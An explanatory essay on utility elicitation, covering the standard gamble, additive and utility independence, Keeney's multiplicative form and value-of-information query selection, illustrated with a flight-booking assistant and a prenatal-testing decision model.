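# Eliciting Multi-Attribute Utility Functions: Additive Independence and Boutilier's Query Methods

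## Why it is hard to ask a person for a utility function

Utility elicitation is the practice of asking a person questions to work out how much they value each possible result of a decision. Usually someone or something else, such as a doctor, a travel agent or a piece of software, will make or recommend the choice. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, worked on the software case with co-authors through the 2000s. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, says the basic reason for asking is that utility functions can vary widely from user to user even when everything else about the decision stays the same. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.) For example, a booking program can use the same timetable for every traveller, but it has to learn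 each traveller's preferences separately.

Prenatal testing for Down's syndrome shows what can happen when nobody asks patients for their utility functions. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that risk against the chance of having a child with the condition. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports that clinicians often fell back on one "universal" utility function for all patients, and so recommended testing for every woman above 35. In the Stanford decision model that the paper analyses, the best course of action depended heavily on each woman's attitudes to the two risks.

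### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Take an assistant that books flights. An *outcome* is a full description of what happens to the traveller, and an *attribute* is one feature of that description, with a finite list of possible levels. Suppose the assistant uses four attributes:

- class: first, business or coach
- connections: none, one or two
- duration: under 4 hours, 4–6, 6–8, 8–10, or over 10
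- delay on arrival: none, up to 30 minutes, 30–60 minutes, one to two hours, or more than two hours

An outcome has one level for each attribute, so there are 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 of them.

Nobody knows the delay at the time of booking. To buy a ticket is therefore to accept a *lottery*, meaning a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A *utility function* u gives every outcome a number, and the *expected utility* of a decision d is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

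EU(d) = Σ Pr(s | d) × u(s), summed over all outcomes s.

Numbers assigned to outcomes are a person's utility function only if the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. By convention, the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

Suppose a traveller's utility is 0.80 for a non-stop coach flight that takes under four hours and lands on time, 0.30 for the same flight landing more than two hours late, and 0.65 for a coach flight with one connection that takes 4–6 hours and lands on time. The non-stop lands on time on 80% of days and more than two hours late on the rest, while the connecting flight always lands on time. Booking the non-stop has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70, which is higher than 0.65, so the assistant should book it.

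### Why a ranking is not enough

Most people could easily rank the three flights, but a ranking isn't enough to choose a ticket, because two people with the same ranking may need different ones. Suppose a second traveller ranks the three outcomes in the same order as the first but has a meeting soon after landing. For this traveller, the late arrival is worth only 0.10 and the connecting flight 0.70. The non-stop flight now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.66, so the connecting flight is the better choice.

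The assistant also can't make up numbers that fit the ranking, because different numbers can favor different gambles. *Decision Theory* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two gambles, each offering even chances of two prizes. The prizes are worth 2 and 4 in the first gamble and 0 and 5 in the second, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four prizes unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now has the higher average.

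Price is another reason. An assistant cannot work out whether a traveller would pay $180 more for a non-stop flight just from the traveller's preference for non-stop flights over connecting ones. A ranking of every flight at every price, with price as a fifth attribute, would answer the question, but it would be a far longer list for the traveller to produce. Boutilier's course slides, *2534 Lecture 3*, describe how companies deal with the same difficulty when they choose suppliers. A buyer may feel sure that one supplier is getting too much of the business and still find it hard to say how much a one per cent cut in that share is worth. In practice the buyer sets a limit, reruns the software, looks at the new total cost and tries again, often hundreds of times.

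A program that elicits preferences also has to know when to stop asking questions. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) concede in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that a complete ranking is enough to pick the best option if nothing is uncertain. But a complete ranking of thousands of options is rarely available, and a program with a partial one may recommend something worse than the best. Without some measure of how strongly the person prefers one option to another, the program can't judge whether the difference is small enough to stop.

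### The standard gamble

The classic way to measure utilities is the *standard gamble*, in which a person chooses between one outcome for sure and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up in 1944. The flight assistant would use it as follows.

1. Fix the two ends of the scale. The best trip is first class, non-stop, under four hours and on time (utility 1). The worst is coach with two connections, over ten hours long and more than two hours late (utility 0).
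2. Pick the outcome to measure, say the punctual coach flight with one connection.
3. Offer the traveller a choice between that flight for certain and a gamble that gives the best trip with probability p and the worst trip otherwise.
4. Vary p. At 0.5 the traveller keeps the flight. At 0.9 the traveller takes the gamble, and again at 0.7. At 0.6 it is the flight once more.
5. At 0.65 the traveller cannot choose. The gamble's expected utility is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.65, and since the traveller is indifferent between the gamble and the flight, the flight's utility must be 0.65 too.

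The 0.65 places the flight between the worst trip at 0 and the best at 1, and those two endpoint values are arbitrary. On a scale from 0 to 100 the same flight would score 65, and every decision would be the same. This also means that different people's utilities are not on a common scale. Two travellers may both answer 0.65 even if the worst trip would be a minor annoyance to one and a disaster for the other, so an assistant that books for a couple cannot simply add their utilities.

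Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's choices between lotteries follow expected utility if the person's preferences satisfy a few conditions. One condition, transitivity, requires that a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. Another, completeness, requires that the person can compare any two options, and it is the more awkward of the two for elicitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness is more compelling when the options resemble each other, as investment portfolios do. Flights are probably similar enough too, but a traveller may never have thought about nine hours in business class with two connections. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, note that most work on elicitation assumes people know their preferences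 in advance, when often they have never encountered or considered the situations they are asked about.

Chajewska and her co-authors give a typical wording for the medical version of the gamble. The patient imagines living with some limiting condition and hears of an experimental pill that cures it p percent of the time and causes a painless death the rest of the time. The interviewer asks whether the patient would take the pill, then repeats the question with different values of p until the answer changes. Most commonly, interviewers lower p in small steps, but some halve the range each time and others alternate between high and low values. The final number depends partly on which procedure the interviewer picks, which makes it a less reliable measure of the patient's preferences.

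### How the work multiplies

The procedure so far measures the utility of only one flight. The utilities of the best and worst trips are set by convention, which leaves 223 outcomes to measure. If the assistant asks five yes-or-no questions about each outcome, halving the range every time, it can narrow each utility to an interval about 0.03 wide. That takes 1,115 questions, and at ten seconds each, the traveller would be answering for just over three hours. Chajewska and colleagues remark that a decision tool that requires an interview several hours long is unlikely to be widely used. They add that people need training before they can answer such questions, and that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers afterwards.

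A problem with four attributes is also very small. Each new attribute multiplies the number of outcomes by its number of levels. Adding price, divided into ten bands, would raise the 225 outcomes to 2,250. A yes-or-no attribute for refundability would double that to 4,500, and ten more yes-or-no attributes, such as a window seat or a meal, would bring the total to 4,608,000. Boutilier and colleagues' car-rental test case has 26 attributes with between two and nine levels each, and 61,917,360,000 possible configurations. A customer who considered one configuration per second, nonstop, would need almost 2,000 years to get through them all.

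To count the levels, we only add across attributes. The flight assistant has 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 16 levels, few enough that a person could plausibly talk about each one. This is why *additive independence*, the assumption that lets utility be a sum of one term per attribute, is attractive.

### Yes-or-no questions

The most direct way to use the standard gamble is to ask the person to name the indifference probability. One answer then fixes a utility exactly, but Hui and Boutilier call such questions "practically impossible to answer with confidence". For example, most travellers could say whether they would risk a dreadful journey for a 90% chance of a wonderful one, but very few could explain why their limit is 65% and not 60%.

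Two other kinds of question are simpler. A *bound query* fixes the probability and asks only whether the person prefers the certain outcome or the gamble, so the answer shows whether the outcome's utility is above or below a given number. A *comparison query* asks which of two outcomes the person prefers, with no probabilities involved.

| Question | Flight version | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
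| Standard gamble with a named probability | "What chance of the best trip, with the worst trip otherwise, would be exactly as good to you as this flight?" | The flight's utility, as a single number |
| Bound query | "Would you rather have this flight, or a 70% chance of the best trip and a 30% chance of the worst?" | The flight's utility is above 0.7, or below it |
| Comparison query | "Would you rather fly non-stop in coach or with one connection in business class?" | Which of two utilities is higher, with no indication of how much |

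All three come in a *global* form, about complete outcomes, and a *local* form, about one attribute or a small group of them. In a local bound query, a person might choose between business class for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of first class and a 40% chance of coach, with the rest of the trip unchanged. This is much easier to picture than two full itineraries. But the query is valid only if the answer does not depend on the rest of the trip.

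The argument for yes-or-no questions is that people are better at comparing things than at putting numbers on them, an observation Boutilier and colleagues take from the decision-analysis literature. A bound query asks for a comparison instead of a number, but each answer only narrows the range in which the number lies. As the range shrinks, each new question falls closer to the person's point of indifference, so the last refinements to the estimate are the hardest to get and the least reliable. Chajewska and her co-authors describe replies as most reliable far from that point and most error-prone right around it, and Hui and Boutilier likewise expect the questions to become harder to answer with confidence as the bounds close in.

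### Two costs to weigh

The assistant seldom needs exact utilities. Suppose it already knows the 0.80 and the 0.65 for the first traveller, but not the utility v of a two-hour delay on the non-stop. The non-stop is the better booking whenever 0.64 + 0.2v is more than 0.65, which means v is above 0.05. One bound query at 0.05 is therefore enough to choose the booking, and it is easy to answer because the true value, 0.30, is far from 0.05. The assistant doesn't need to ask about some utilities at all. If the airline has no first-class cabin on the route, 75 of the 225 outcomes cannot happen, so their utilities don't affect which ticket to buy.

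Boutilier weighs the cost of asking questions against the loss from a poor decision. Each question q has a cost c(q), which covers the mental burden on the user, the time it takes and anything else that makes answering unpleasant. The loss is the gap in expected utility between the best available choice and the one the system makes, both judged by the person's true utility function. If the assistant wrongly books the connecting flight for the first traveller, the loss is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05. Another question is worth asking only when the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the question's cost, and the system must also calculate which question to ask next. For simplicity, Boutilier's model gives each question a constant cost, though each further question presumably tries a real traveller's patience more than the last.

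The same questions could go to someone building an AI system. Designers usually write down an objective for the machine to pursue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that this becomes less and less tenable in real applications because it is hard to specify objectives "completely and correctly". Russell writes elsewhere that people cannot necessarily articulate what they value, so a machine should start out uncertain about human preferences. Asking people questions is one way to reduce that uncertainty. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the bound query to the reward function, which gives an agent a number for each action in each situation. The designer doesn't have to write down those numbers, only judge whether a particular one is at least some stated value. This question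 again reduces to a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

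## Additive independence and the full interview, 1965–1976

Many rating schemes score people or products on separate features and add up the points. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Peter Fishburn, an American mathematician who worked on decision theory, observed that most such schemes rely on some kind of independence between the features, often implicitly. Nobody had yet given a satisfactory definition of that independence for choices between gambles, and Fishburn supplied one. If a traveller's preferences fit this definition, the flight assistant can replace its table of 225 utilities with four short lists of numbers, one for each attribute.

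### Lotteries that differ only in their pairings

The condition depends on *marginal probabilities*. For example, the marginal probability of business class is the total chance of flying business, whatever the duration or delay. The outcomes in the two lotteries below vary only in class and duration, with connections and delay held fixed. The probabilities come from an example in Boutilier's lecture slides.

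| Outcome | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Business, under 4 hours | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Coach, under 4 hours | 0 | 0.12 |
| Business, over 10 hours | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Coach, over 10 hours | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Both lotteries give a 60% chance of business class and a 30% chance of a short flight. They differ only in how the levels are combined. In lottery A every short flight is in business class, while in lottery B the chance of business class is 60% on short and long flights alike.

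*Additive independence* means that the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each single attribute the same marginal probabilities. A traveller whose preferences satisfy it doesn't care whether the assistant books A or B. Fishburn (1968), in *Utility Theory*, a survey of the field, sets out what follows. Suppose the person's choices obey expected utility and the list of outcomes is finite. Then additive independence holds if, and only if, utility is a sum with one term per attribute:

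u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u_N(x_N)

Here x₁ is the outcome's level on attribute 1, and so on for all N attributes.

Nobody could check every pair of lotteries with matching marginals. If every combination of levels is a possible outcome, though, Fishburn showed that it is enough to look at 50–50 lotteries. The table gives a sense of why. Going from A to B takes 0.12 of probability away from the first and last rows and adds 0.12 to each of the two in the middle. The change in expected utility is therefore

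0.12 × [u(coach, short) + u(business, long) − u(business, short) − u(coach, long)].

If a traveller is indifferent between a coin flip over the two middle outcomes and a coin flip over the other two, the bracket is zero, so the traveller must also be indifferent between A and B.

### Why the condition gives a sum

If utility is a sum of one term per attribute, additive independence follows. The expected utility of a lottery is then the average of the class term plus the average of the duration term, and so on. The average of the class term depends only on the chances of first, business and coach, and the other terms work the same way, so how classes are paired with durations does not affect the expected utility.

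The other direction takes a few more steps. Boutilier's slides prove it for two attributes by fixing any outcome (r₁, r₂) as a reference and comparing every outcome with it.

1. Take any outcome (x₁, x₂). Compare a 50–50 lottery over (x₁, x₂) and (r₁, r₂) with a 50–50 lottery over (x₁, r₂) and (r₁, x₂). Each lottery gives x₁ or r₁ with equal chances, and x₂ or r₂ with equal chances.
2. The marginals match, so by additive independence the person is indifferent, and the two expected utilities are equal: ½u(x₁, x₂) + ½u(r₁, r₂) = ½u(x₁, r₂) + ½u(r₁, x₂).
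3. Double both sides and rearrange: u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, r₂) + u(r₁, x₂) − u(r₁, r₂).
4. Let u₁(x₁) = u(x₁, r₂) and u₂(x₂) = u(r₁, x₂) − u(r₁, r₂). Then u(x₁, x₂) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂).

The proof extends to more attributes by treating all but the first as a single attribute, splitting off the first term, and repeating with what is left. It doesn't use the size of a level or the distance between two levels, so it works as well for cabin classes as for hours. Fishburn's theorem likewise places no restriction on what the attributes are.

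### The interview

For an interview, it helps to write the sum in a slightly different way:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λ_N v_N(x_N), or Σ λᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) for short.

Each vᵢ is a *local value function*, which scores the levels of one attribute from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each λᵢ is a *scaling constant*, the weight of that attribute in total utility. The scaling constants are positive and add to 1, so the best trip has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The American decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote the standard account of how to measure both. Their manuscript, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), became a book the following year.

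The interviewer starts with one attribute at a time. For class, the best level is first and the worst is coach, so the interviewer only has to ask about business. In a local standard gamble, the traveller chooses between business class for certain and a chance p of first class, otherwise coach. If the traveller is indifferent at p = 0.7, then v(business) = 0.7. Under additive independence, the rest of the trip contributes the same to both options and cancels out. Connections also need only one gamble. Duration and delay have five levels each, so they need three gambles apiece.

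The eight answers describe the traveller's preferences within each attribute but don't show how the traveller would trade a better seat against a shorter delay, so the interviewer has to ask about complete trips. The interviewer starts from the worst trip (coach, two connections, over ten hours, more than two hours late) and improves only the class, to first. If a standard gamble puts the utility of that trip at 0.20, the scaling constant for class is also 0.20, because every other term is zero. With everything else at its worst, the same question gives 0.10 for a non-stop flight and 0.20 for a flight of under four hours. The constants must sum to 1, so the constant for delay is 0.50.

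| Attribute | Local values | Scaling constant |
|---|---|---|
| Class | first 1, business 0.7, coach 0 | 0.20 |
| Connections | none 1, one 0.3, two 0 | 0.10 |
| Duration | under 4 hours 1, 4–6 hours 0.6, 6–8 hours 0.4, 8–10 hours 0.1, over 10 hours 0 | 0.20 |
| Delay | none 1, up to 30 minutes 0.9, 30–60 minutes 0.7, one to two hours 0.3, more than two hours 0 | 0.50 |

These numbers fit the first traveller in the previous section. The punctual non-stop flight in coach has a utility of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.80, which falls to 0.30 if it lands more than two hours late. The punctual coach flight with one connection that takes 4–6 hours has a utility of 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.50 = 0.65. The assistant can also work out the utility of trips that never came up in the interview. For a business-class flight with one connection that takes 6–8 hours and lands 45 minutes late, it adds 0.14, 0.03,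 0.08 and 0.35 to get 0.60.

The worst trip is a convenient reference outcome, but it is strange to think about. Boutilier's slides allow any familiar outcome as the reference, such as the car the customer already drives. For each attribute, the interviewer then asks about two versions of the reference outcome, one with that attribute at its best and one with it at its worst, and subtracts the second utility from the first. The questions are more natural, but the interview is longer because it takes up to 2N global gambles.

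A scaling constant depends on the range of its attribute and is easy to misread as the attribute's importance. The 0.50 for delay measures the improvement from more than two hours late to on time. It doesn't mean that this traveller cares more about punctuality than about comfort in general. Suppose the assistant only considers airlines that are never more than an hour late. The delay term can then vary by only 0.50 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15. After rescaling so that the four constants again add up to 1, delay gets 0.23 and class gets 0.31. Class now has the larger weight, although the traveller's preferences haven't changed. An interviewer who just asks "How important is delay to you?" leaves the range unstated, which is one way that stated weights can be wrong.

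### 223 numbers or 11

Write kᵢ for the number of levels of attribute i. Leaving out the best and worst outcomes, the full table for the flights has

Πkᵢ − 2 = 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 − 2 = 223

free numbers. In the additive model, convention fixes two levels of every local value function, and the last scaling constant follows from the others. The count is therefore

Σ(kᵢ − 2) + (N − 1) = (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) + 3 = 11.

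Only three of the eleven require the traveller to think about complete trips.

The gap widens quickly with more attributes. Adding price in ten bands would bring the additive model to 20 numbers, against 2,248 for the full table. For the car-rental problem, with its 26 attributes of at most nine levels each, an additive model would need no more than 26 × 7 + 25 = 207 numbers instead of billions. Measuring each number may take several yes-or-no questions.

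### When business class matters more on long flights

All of this depends on the traveller being indifferent to how the levels pair up, and many people aren't. Suppose another traveller finds coach tolerable for three hours and miserable for twelve. With connections and delay fixed, the traveller's true utilities are:

| | 3 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Coach | 0.75 | 0.40 |

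Business class adds 0.05 on the short flight and 0.20 on the long one, but an additive model has room for only one number. A test with two coin flips exposes the problem:

- Heads, a short flight in business. Tails, a long flight in coach.
- Heads, a short flight in coach. Tails, a long flight in business.

Each lottery gives even chances of business and coach, and even chances of a short and a long flight. Under additive independence, the traveller would be indifferent between the two lotteries. But their expected utilities are 0.60 and 0.675, and the traveller will readily choose the second because it rules out twelve hours in coach.

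The harm an additive model does depends on the questions used to build it. If the interviewer asked about class with a long flight as the reference, the assistant values business class at 0.20 on every flight. On a short flight, it might have to choose between an on-time coach ticket and a business ticket that arrives late enough to lower utility by 0.15. It picks business for an apparent gain of 0.05, but the traveller loses 0.10 because business class is worth only 0.05 on the short flight.

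Fishburn gave a more everyday example, about dinner tonight and dinner tomorrow. One coin flip gives steak on both nights or lobster on both nights. The other gives steak and then lobster, or lobster and then steak. Both give a one-half chance of steak each night, but anyone who likes variety will prefer the second. *Utility Theory* calls additive independence a simplifying assumption and concedes that no "common-sense argument" supports it in every situation.

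### Two weaker conditions that people mistake for it

The traveller who hates long flights in coach could still truthfully say, "I always prefer business to coach, and I always prefer a shorter flight." This statement shows only *preferential independence*, which isn't enough to justify adding the values of class and duration. A group of attributes has this property if the person's ranking of sure outcomes that differ only in those attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the other attributes.

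*Utility independence* is stronger than preferential independence but weaker than additive independence. It applies the same requirement to lotteries, so the person's preferences among lotteries over one attribute, with the others fixed, must not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney (1976) explains in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* that utility independence implies preferential independence, because a sure outcome is a lottery with a single result, but the reverse doesn't hold.

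Each condition can fail while the weaker ones hold. In *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, the psychologists Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973) collected examples, including one from their own preferences about where to live. Other things being equal, they always preferred a farm to a city apartment, and a 20-minute drive to work over an hour's drive. They preferred the farm with the long drive to the apartment with the short one if a high-speed transit line was nearby, but reversed that preference if it wasn't. Each attribute on its own was preferentially independent of the others, but the pair of home and drive was not.

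Their example for utility independence is a choice between $15 for certain and an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50. Somebody who also gets a color television either way may take the gamble, because the television would soften a loss. Without the television, the same person may prefer the $15. The person prefers more money to less with or without the television, so questions about sure outcomes would not reveal the change.

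Winterfeldt and Fischer illustrate additive independence with a coin flip for a car and some cash. In one version, the prizes are a nearly new Porsche with $4,000 or an old Volkswagen with no cash. In the other, they are the Porsche with no cash or the Volkswagen with $4,000. Winterfeldt and Fischer expect most people to choose the second version because both outcomes are fairly good. They did not run an experiment to test this and thought one was hardly necessary.

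They also show that adding points can rank sure outcomes correctly but fail for gambles. Suppose each of two attributes is worth 1 or 3 points, and a person ranks sure outcomes by their total but has a utility for gambles equal to the base-2 logarithm of that total. A coin flip between totals of 2 and 6 has an expected utility of about 1.79, while a sure total of 4 has a utility of 2. The person therefore prefers a coin flip between the two middling outcomes, which both total 4, to one between the two extremes, even though the marginals match: each attribute has an equal chance of being worth 1 or 3 points in both flips. A points scheme that reproduces someone's ranking of flights may still choose badly when delays are uncertain.

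### The multiplicative form

Much of the simplification remains if a person's preferences satisfy utility independence but not additive independence. Keeney introduced utility independence in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) and showed that the additive function is a special case of the forms that follow from it.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, derive the result for two attributes. If class is utility independent of duration, the traveller's utilities for the cabins on a long flight must produce the same choices between gambles as those on a short flight. Two utility functions do that only if one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Additive independence is stricter because it allows the shift but not the stretch. If duration is also utility independent of class, the two requirements together leave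 only one possible form:

u = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + θλ₁λ₂v₁v₂

The new number θ measures the interaction between the two attributes, and when θ is 0 the utility function is again a sum. The attributes are complements if θ is positive, so each is worth more when the other is good, and substitutes if θ is negative, so one partly makes up for the lack of the other.

The traveller who dislikes long flights in coach fits this form with a negative θ. If we rescale the four utilities so that the long coach flight is 0 and the short business flight is 1, the long business flight is 0.5 and the short coach flight is 0.875. These last two values are the scaling constants, and they add up to 1.375. Since the best outcome must have a utility of 1, θ = (1 − 1.375) / (0.5 × 0.875) ≈ −0.86.

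With any number of attributes, the formula becomes 1 + θu(x) = Π[1 + θλᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)]. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), Keeney gives the conditions under which a utility function over three or more attributes is either additive or multiplicative. One attribute, say delay, must be utility independent of all the others, and each pair made up of delay and one other attribute must be preferentially independent of the rest. For the flights, this means four conditions, one per attribute. None requires the traveller to consider trade-offs among more than two attributes at once, so Keeney argued in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) that decision makers can reasonably be expected to judge whether the conditions suit their problem.

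The interview uses the same local gambles, but the interviewer now has to ask the fourth question about complete trips instead of inferring the answer, which makes 12 numbers instead of 11. If the four scaling constants add up to 1, the utility function is additive. If they add up to more, θ lies between −1 and 0, and if they add up to less, θ is positive. The extra question therefore also gives a rough check on additivity. Four answers about unfamiliar gambles will rarely add up to exactly 1, so the analyst has to decide how large a gap to attribute to error.

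Using a single θ for every pair of attributes is very restrictive. If business class matters more on long flights, the formula makes it matter more on late flights too, whether or not the traveller feels that way. The more flexible *multilinear* form gives each combination of attributes its own interaction constant, but the number of constants doubles with each new attribute. In an early study of how safe it is to land an aircraft under different conditions, twenty US Air Force pilots had to supply eight constants for three attributes: cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Keeney considered only the additive and multiplicative forms practical for four or more attributes.

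### Testing the conditions with a real person

Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe how an analyst can check utility independence. The analyst asks which sure level of one attribute would be just as good as a 50–50 gamble on that attribute, then repeats the question with another attribute at a low, a middle and a high level. If the answers are about the same, utility independence is plausible. To check additive independence, the analyst picks three or four levels of each attribute and runs the coin-flip test on the combinations. If mutual utility independence already holds, one indifference in the coin-flip test is enough to show that θ = 0, as long as the test uses levels that the person values differently.

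Winterfeldt and Fischer warn that such tests can only rule models out. No finite set of answers proves that a condition holds everywhere, and people also give inconsistent answers. Winterfeldt and Fischer advise looking for easy choices in which a violation would be obvious, like the one with the Porsche. For flights, that would mean testing class against duration first, since common sense suggests that the two interact.

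Researchers reported that their early applications of the method went well. For his doctoral thesis, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about two attributes: how much of the blood that doctors requested was unavailable, and how much expired unused. The nurse had no scientific training, but Keeney found that the utility independence conditions held and that the interview went smoothly. In the study of pilots, the researchers compared each pilot's utility function with his or her direct choices between forty pairs of landing conditions and found the match satisfactory. Researchers also applied the method to larger problems, including a six-attribute study of airport development in Mexico City and, in Keeney (1975), *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, a ten-attribute function for members of a consulting firm.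 These cases show that motivated people can get through the interview with an expert beside them, but they are much weaker evidence that a customer could do so alone with a booking program.

### Choosing attributes that add up

Some failures of additivity are small enough to ignore. Winterfeldt and Fischer report that a sum approximates other models rather well when more of each attribute is always better or always worse. Keeney likewise thought the simple forms could be good approximations where their conditions don't quite hold. For the traveller above, the best compromise is to value business class at 0.125, halfway between 0.05 and 0.20. That value is off by 0.075 in either case, which could lead to the wrong choice only when two tickets are close.

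A better response may be to keep duration but replace class with a new attribute, hours spent in a coach seat. On this account, the traveller cares about class only because they dislike sitting in a cramped seat for hours. The short business flight still has a utility of 0.80 and the long one 0.60. Each hour in coach lowers utility by one-sixtieth of a point, so three hours lower it by 0.05 and twelve hours by 0.20. Adding the contributions of the two attributes now gives all four utilities exactly.

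The coin-flip test is no longer evidence against additivity either. The first coin flip now gives an even chance of zero or twelve hours in coach, and the second an even chance of three or zero. The marginal probabilities differ, so additive independence doesn't require the traveller to be indifferent between the two flips.

But someone has to suspect the interaction before they can choose new attributes that remove it, and the new attributes make some combinations of levels impossible. For example, nobody can spend twelve hours in coach on a three-hour flight. Fishburn's shortcut through 50–50 lotteries assumes that every combination is available. The interview also becomes awkward, because it improves one attribute at a time while the others stay at their worst levels, which can produce impossible trips.

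The fallback is to merge the attributes that interact. Class and duration together make a single attribute with 15 levels, and the traveller can give each level any value. The model then needs 13 + 1 + 3 numbers for the local values and 2 for the scaling constants, a total of 19 instead of 11. If delay also interacts with duration, it has to join the same group, which then has 75 levels and brings the total to 75 numbers. Merging all four attributes gives the full table again, with its 223 numbers. Models in which small groups of attributes can overlap are meant to avoid this growth.

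## Choosing questions by their expected value, 2000–2003

The interview for an additive utility function collects all eleven numbers before the assistant books anything, whether or not they affect the choice of ticket. Chajewska and colleagues argued in 2000 that analysing the decision and questioning the person should be a single process. After each answer, the program works out what it would now recommend and uses that to find the question most likely to improve the recommendation.

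This requires a way to make decisions for someone whose utility function is still uncertain. Chajewska and her co-authors treat the function as a random draw from a population. Medical informatics centers were already collecting utility functions from large numbers of patients to judge whether new treatments were worth their cost. A database of these functions gives a starting distribution for the next patient before the program asks any questions.

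### A question worth $44

Suppose three flights are on sale, and past bookings show that travellers on this route have one of two utility functions. Six in ten are on holiday, and the rest have a meeting soon after landing. The table shows each flight's value in dollars to each kind of traveller, after subtracting the fare.

| Flight | On holiday (probability 0.6) | With a meeting (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
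|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap non-stop, often late | $300 | $100 | $220 |
| B: early start and one connection, punctual | $120 | $280 | $184 |
| C: more expensive non-stop, usually punctual | $260 | $230 | $248 |

If the assistant had to choose now, it would book C. Neither kind of traveller likes C best, but it is at most $50 worse than either one's favourite flight, whereas booking A or B for the wrong traveller loses $180.

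Now suppose the assistant can first ask, "Do you prefer A or B?" A holidaymaker will say A and get a flight worth $300, while someone with a meeting will say B and get one worth $280. Before hearing the answer, the assistant can expect a value of 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 280 = $292. Without the question it could expect $248, so the question is worth $44.

That $44 is the question's *expected value of information* (EVOI). In general,

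EVOI(q) = Σ Pr(r) × MEU(P_r) − MEU(P), summed over the possible answers r.

P is the current distribution over utility functions, and P_r is the distribution after answer r. MEU is the expected utility of the best decision under a given distribution. A question has no value if every answer leads to the same booking. For example, the assistant would learn nothing by asking whether the traveller would still take C if it cost $200 more, because both kinds of traveller would say yes.

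The assistant updates P to P_r with Bayes' rule, which also handles unreliable answers. Suppose one traveller in ten gives the wrong answer to the question about A and B. Then 54% of all travellers are holidaymakers who say A, and 4% are people with a meeting who say A by mistake. After hearing "A", the assistant puts the probability of a holiday at 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%. It still books whichever flight the traveller names, but some travellers now get the wrong one. The expected value falls from $292 to $274, and the question is worth only $26.

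### Prenatal testing in a handful of questions

Chajewska and her co-authors applied the idea to the Stanford model of prenatal testing. A strategy in that model specifies which test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after each result. Of the two tests, chorionic villus sampling is more accurate than amniocentesis and available earlier, but it has a higher risk of miscarriage. Each outcome combines five attributes, including the type of test, the condition of the fetus and whether the woman later has a successful pregnancy. These give 108 combinations, some of which are impossible or never arise in practice.

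The program repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the average utility of each outcome under the current distribution. The averages are enough here because expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities.
2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. The program draws many utility functions from the current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how far the current recommendation falls short.
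3. Stop and recommend the strategy if that loss is below a chosen threshold.
4. Otherwise, ask the bound query with the highest EVOI, and rule out every utility function that conflicts with the answer.

Unlike an ordinary standard-gamble interview, this program usually switches to a different outcome after each answer, because narrowing the same utility further is rarely the best use of the next question.

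A bound query can use any number between 0 and 1 as its threshold, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the program only has to consider a short list in step 4. If one outcome's utility varies while the others stay at their averages, the graph of each strategy's expected utility is a straight line. The best threshold is always at a point where two of these lines cross. In the earlier example of the non-stop flight that might land two hours late, the lines were 0.64 + 0.2v and 0.65, which cross at v = 0.05, so the best threshold was 0.05.

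To see why, suppose the program asks at 0.03 instead. It will book the connecting flight if v is below 0.03 and the non-stop if v is above. For values between 0.03 and 0.05, it books the non-stop although the connecting flight is better. Moving the threshold to 0.05 corrects the choice for those values and changes no others, so it can only raise the expected utility. If n strategies are each best for some value of the utility in question, the program needs to check at most 2n − 1 thresholds, and n is no larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree.

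The straight lines depend on the utilities of different outcomes being statistically independent, and often they aren't. A woman who gives a low utility to one outcome involving a child with Down's syndrome will probably give a low utility to the others. When utilities are correlated, Chajewska and her co-authors approximate the true distribution with a single multivariate Gaussian to choose the question, but still use the true distribution to decide when to stop.

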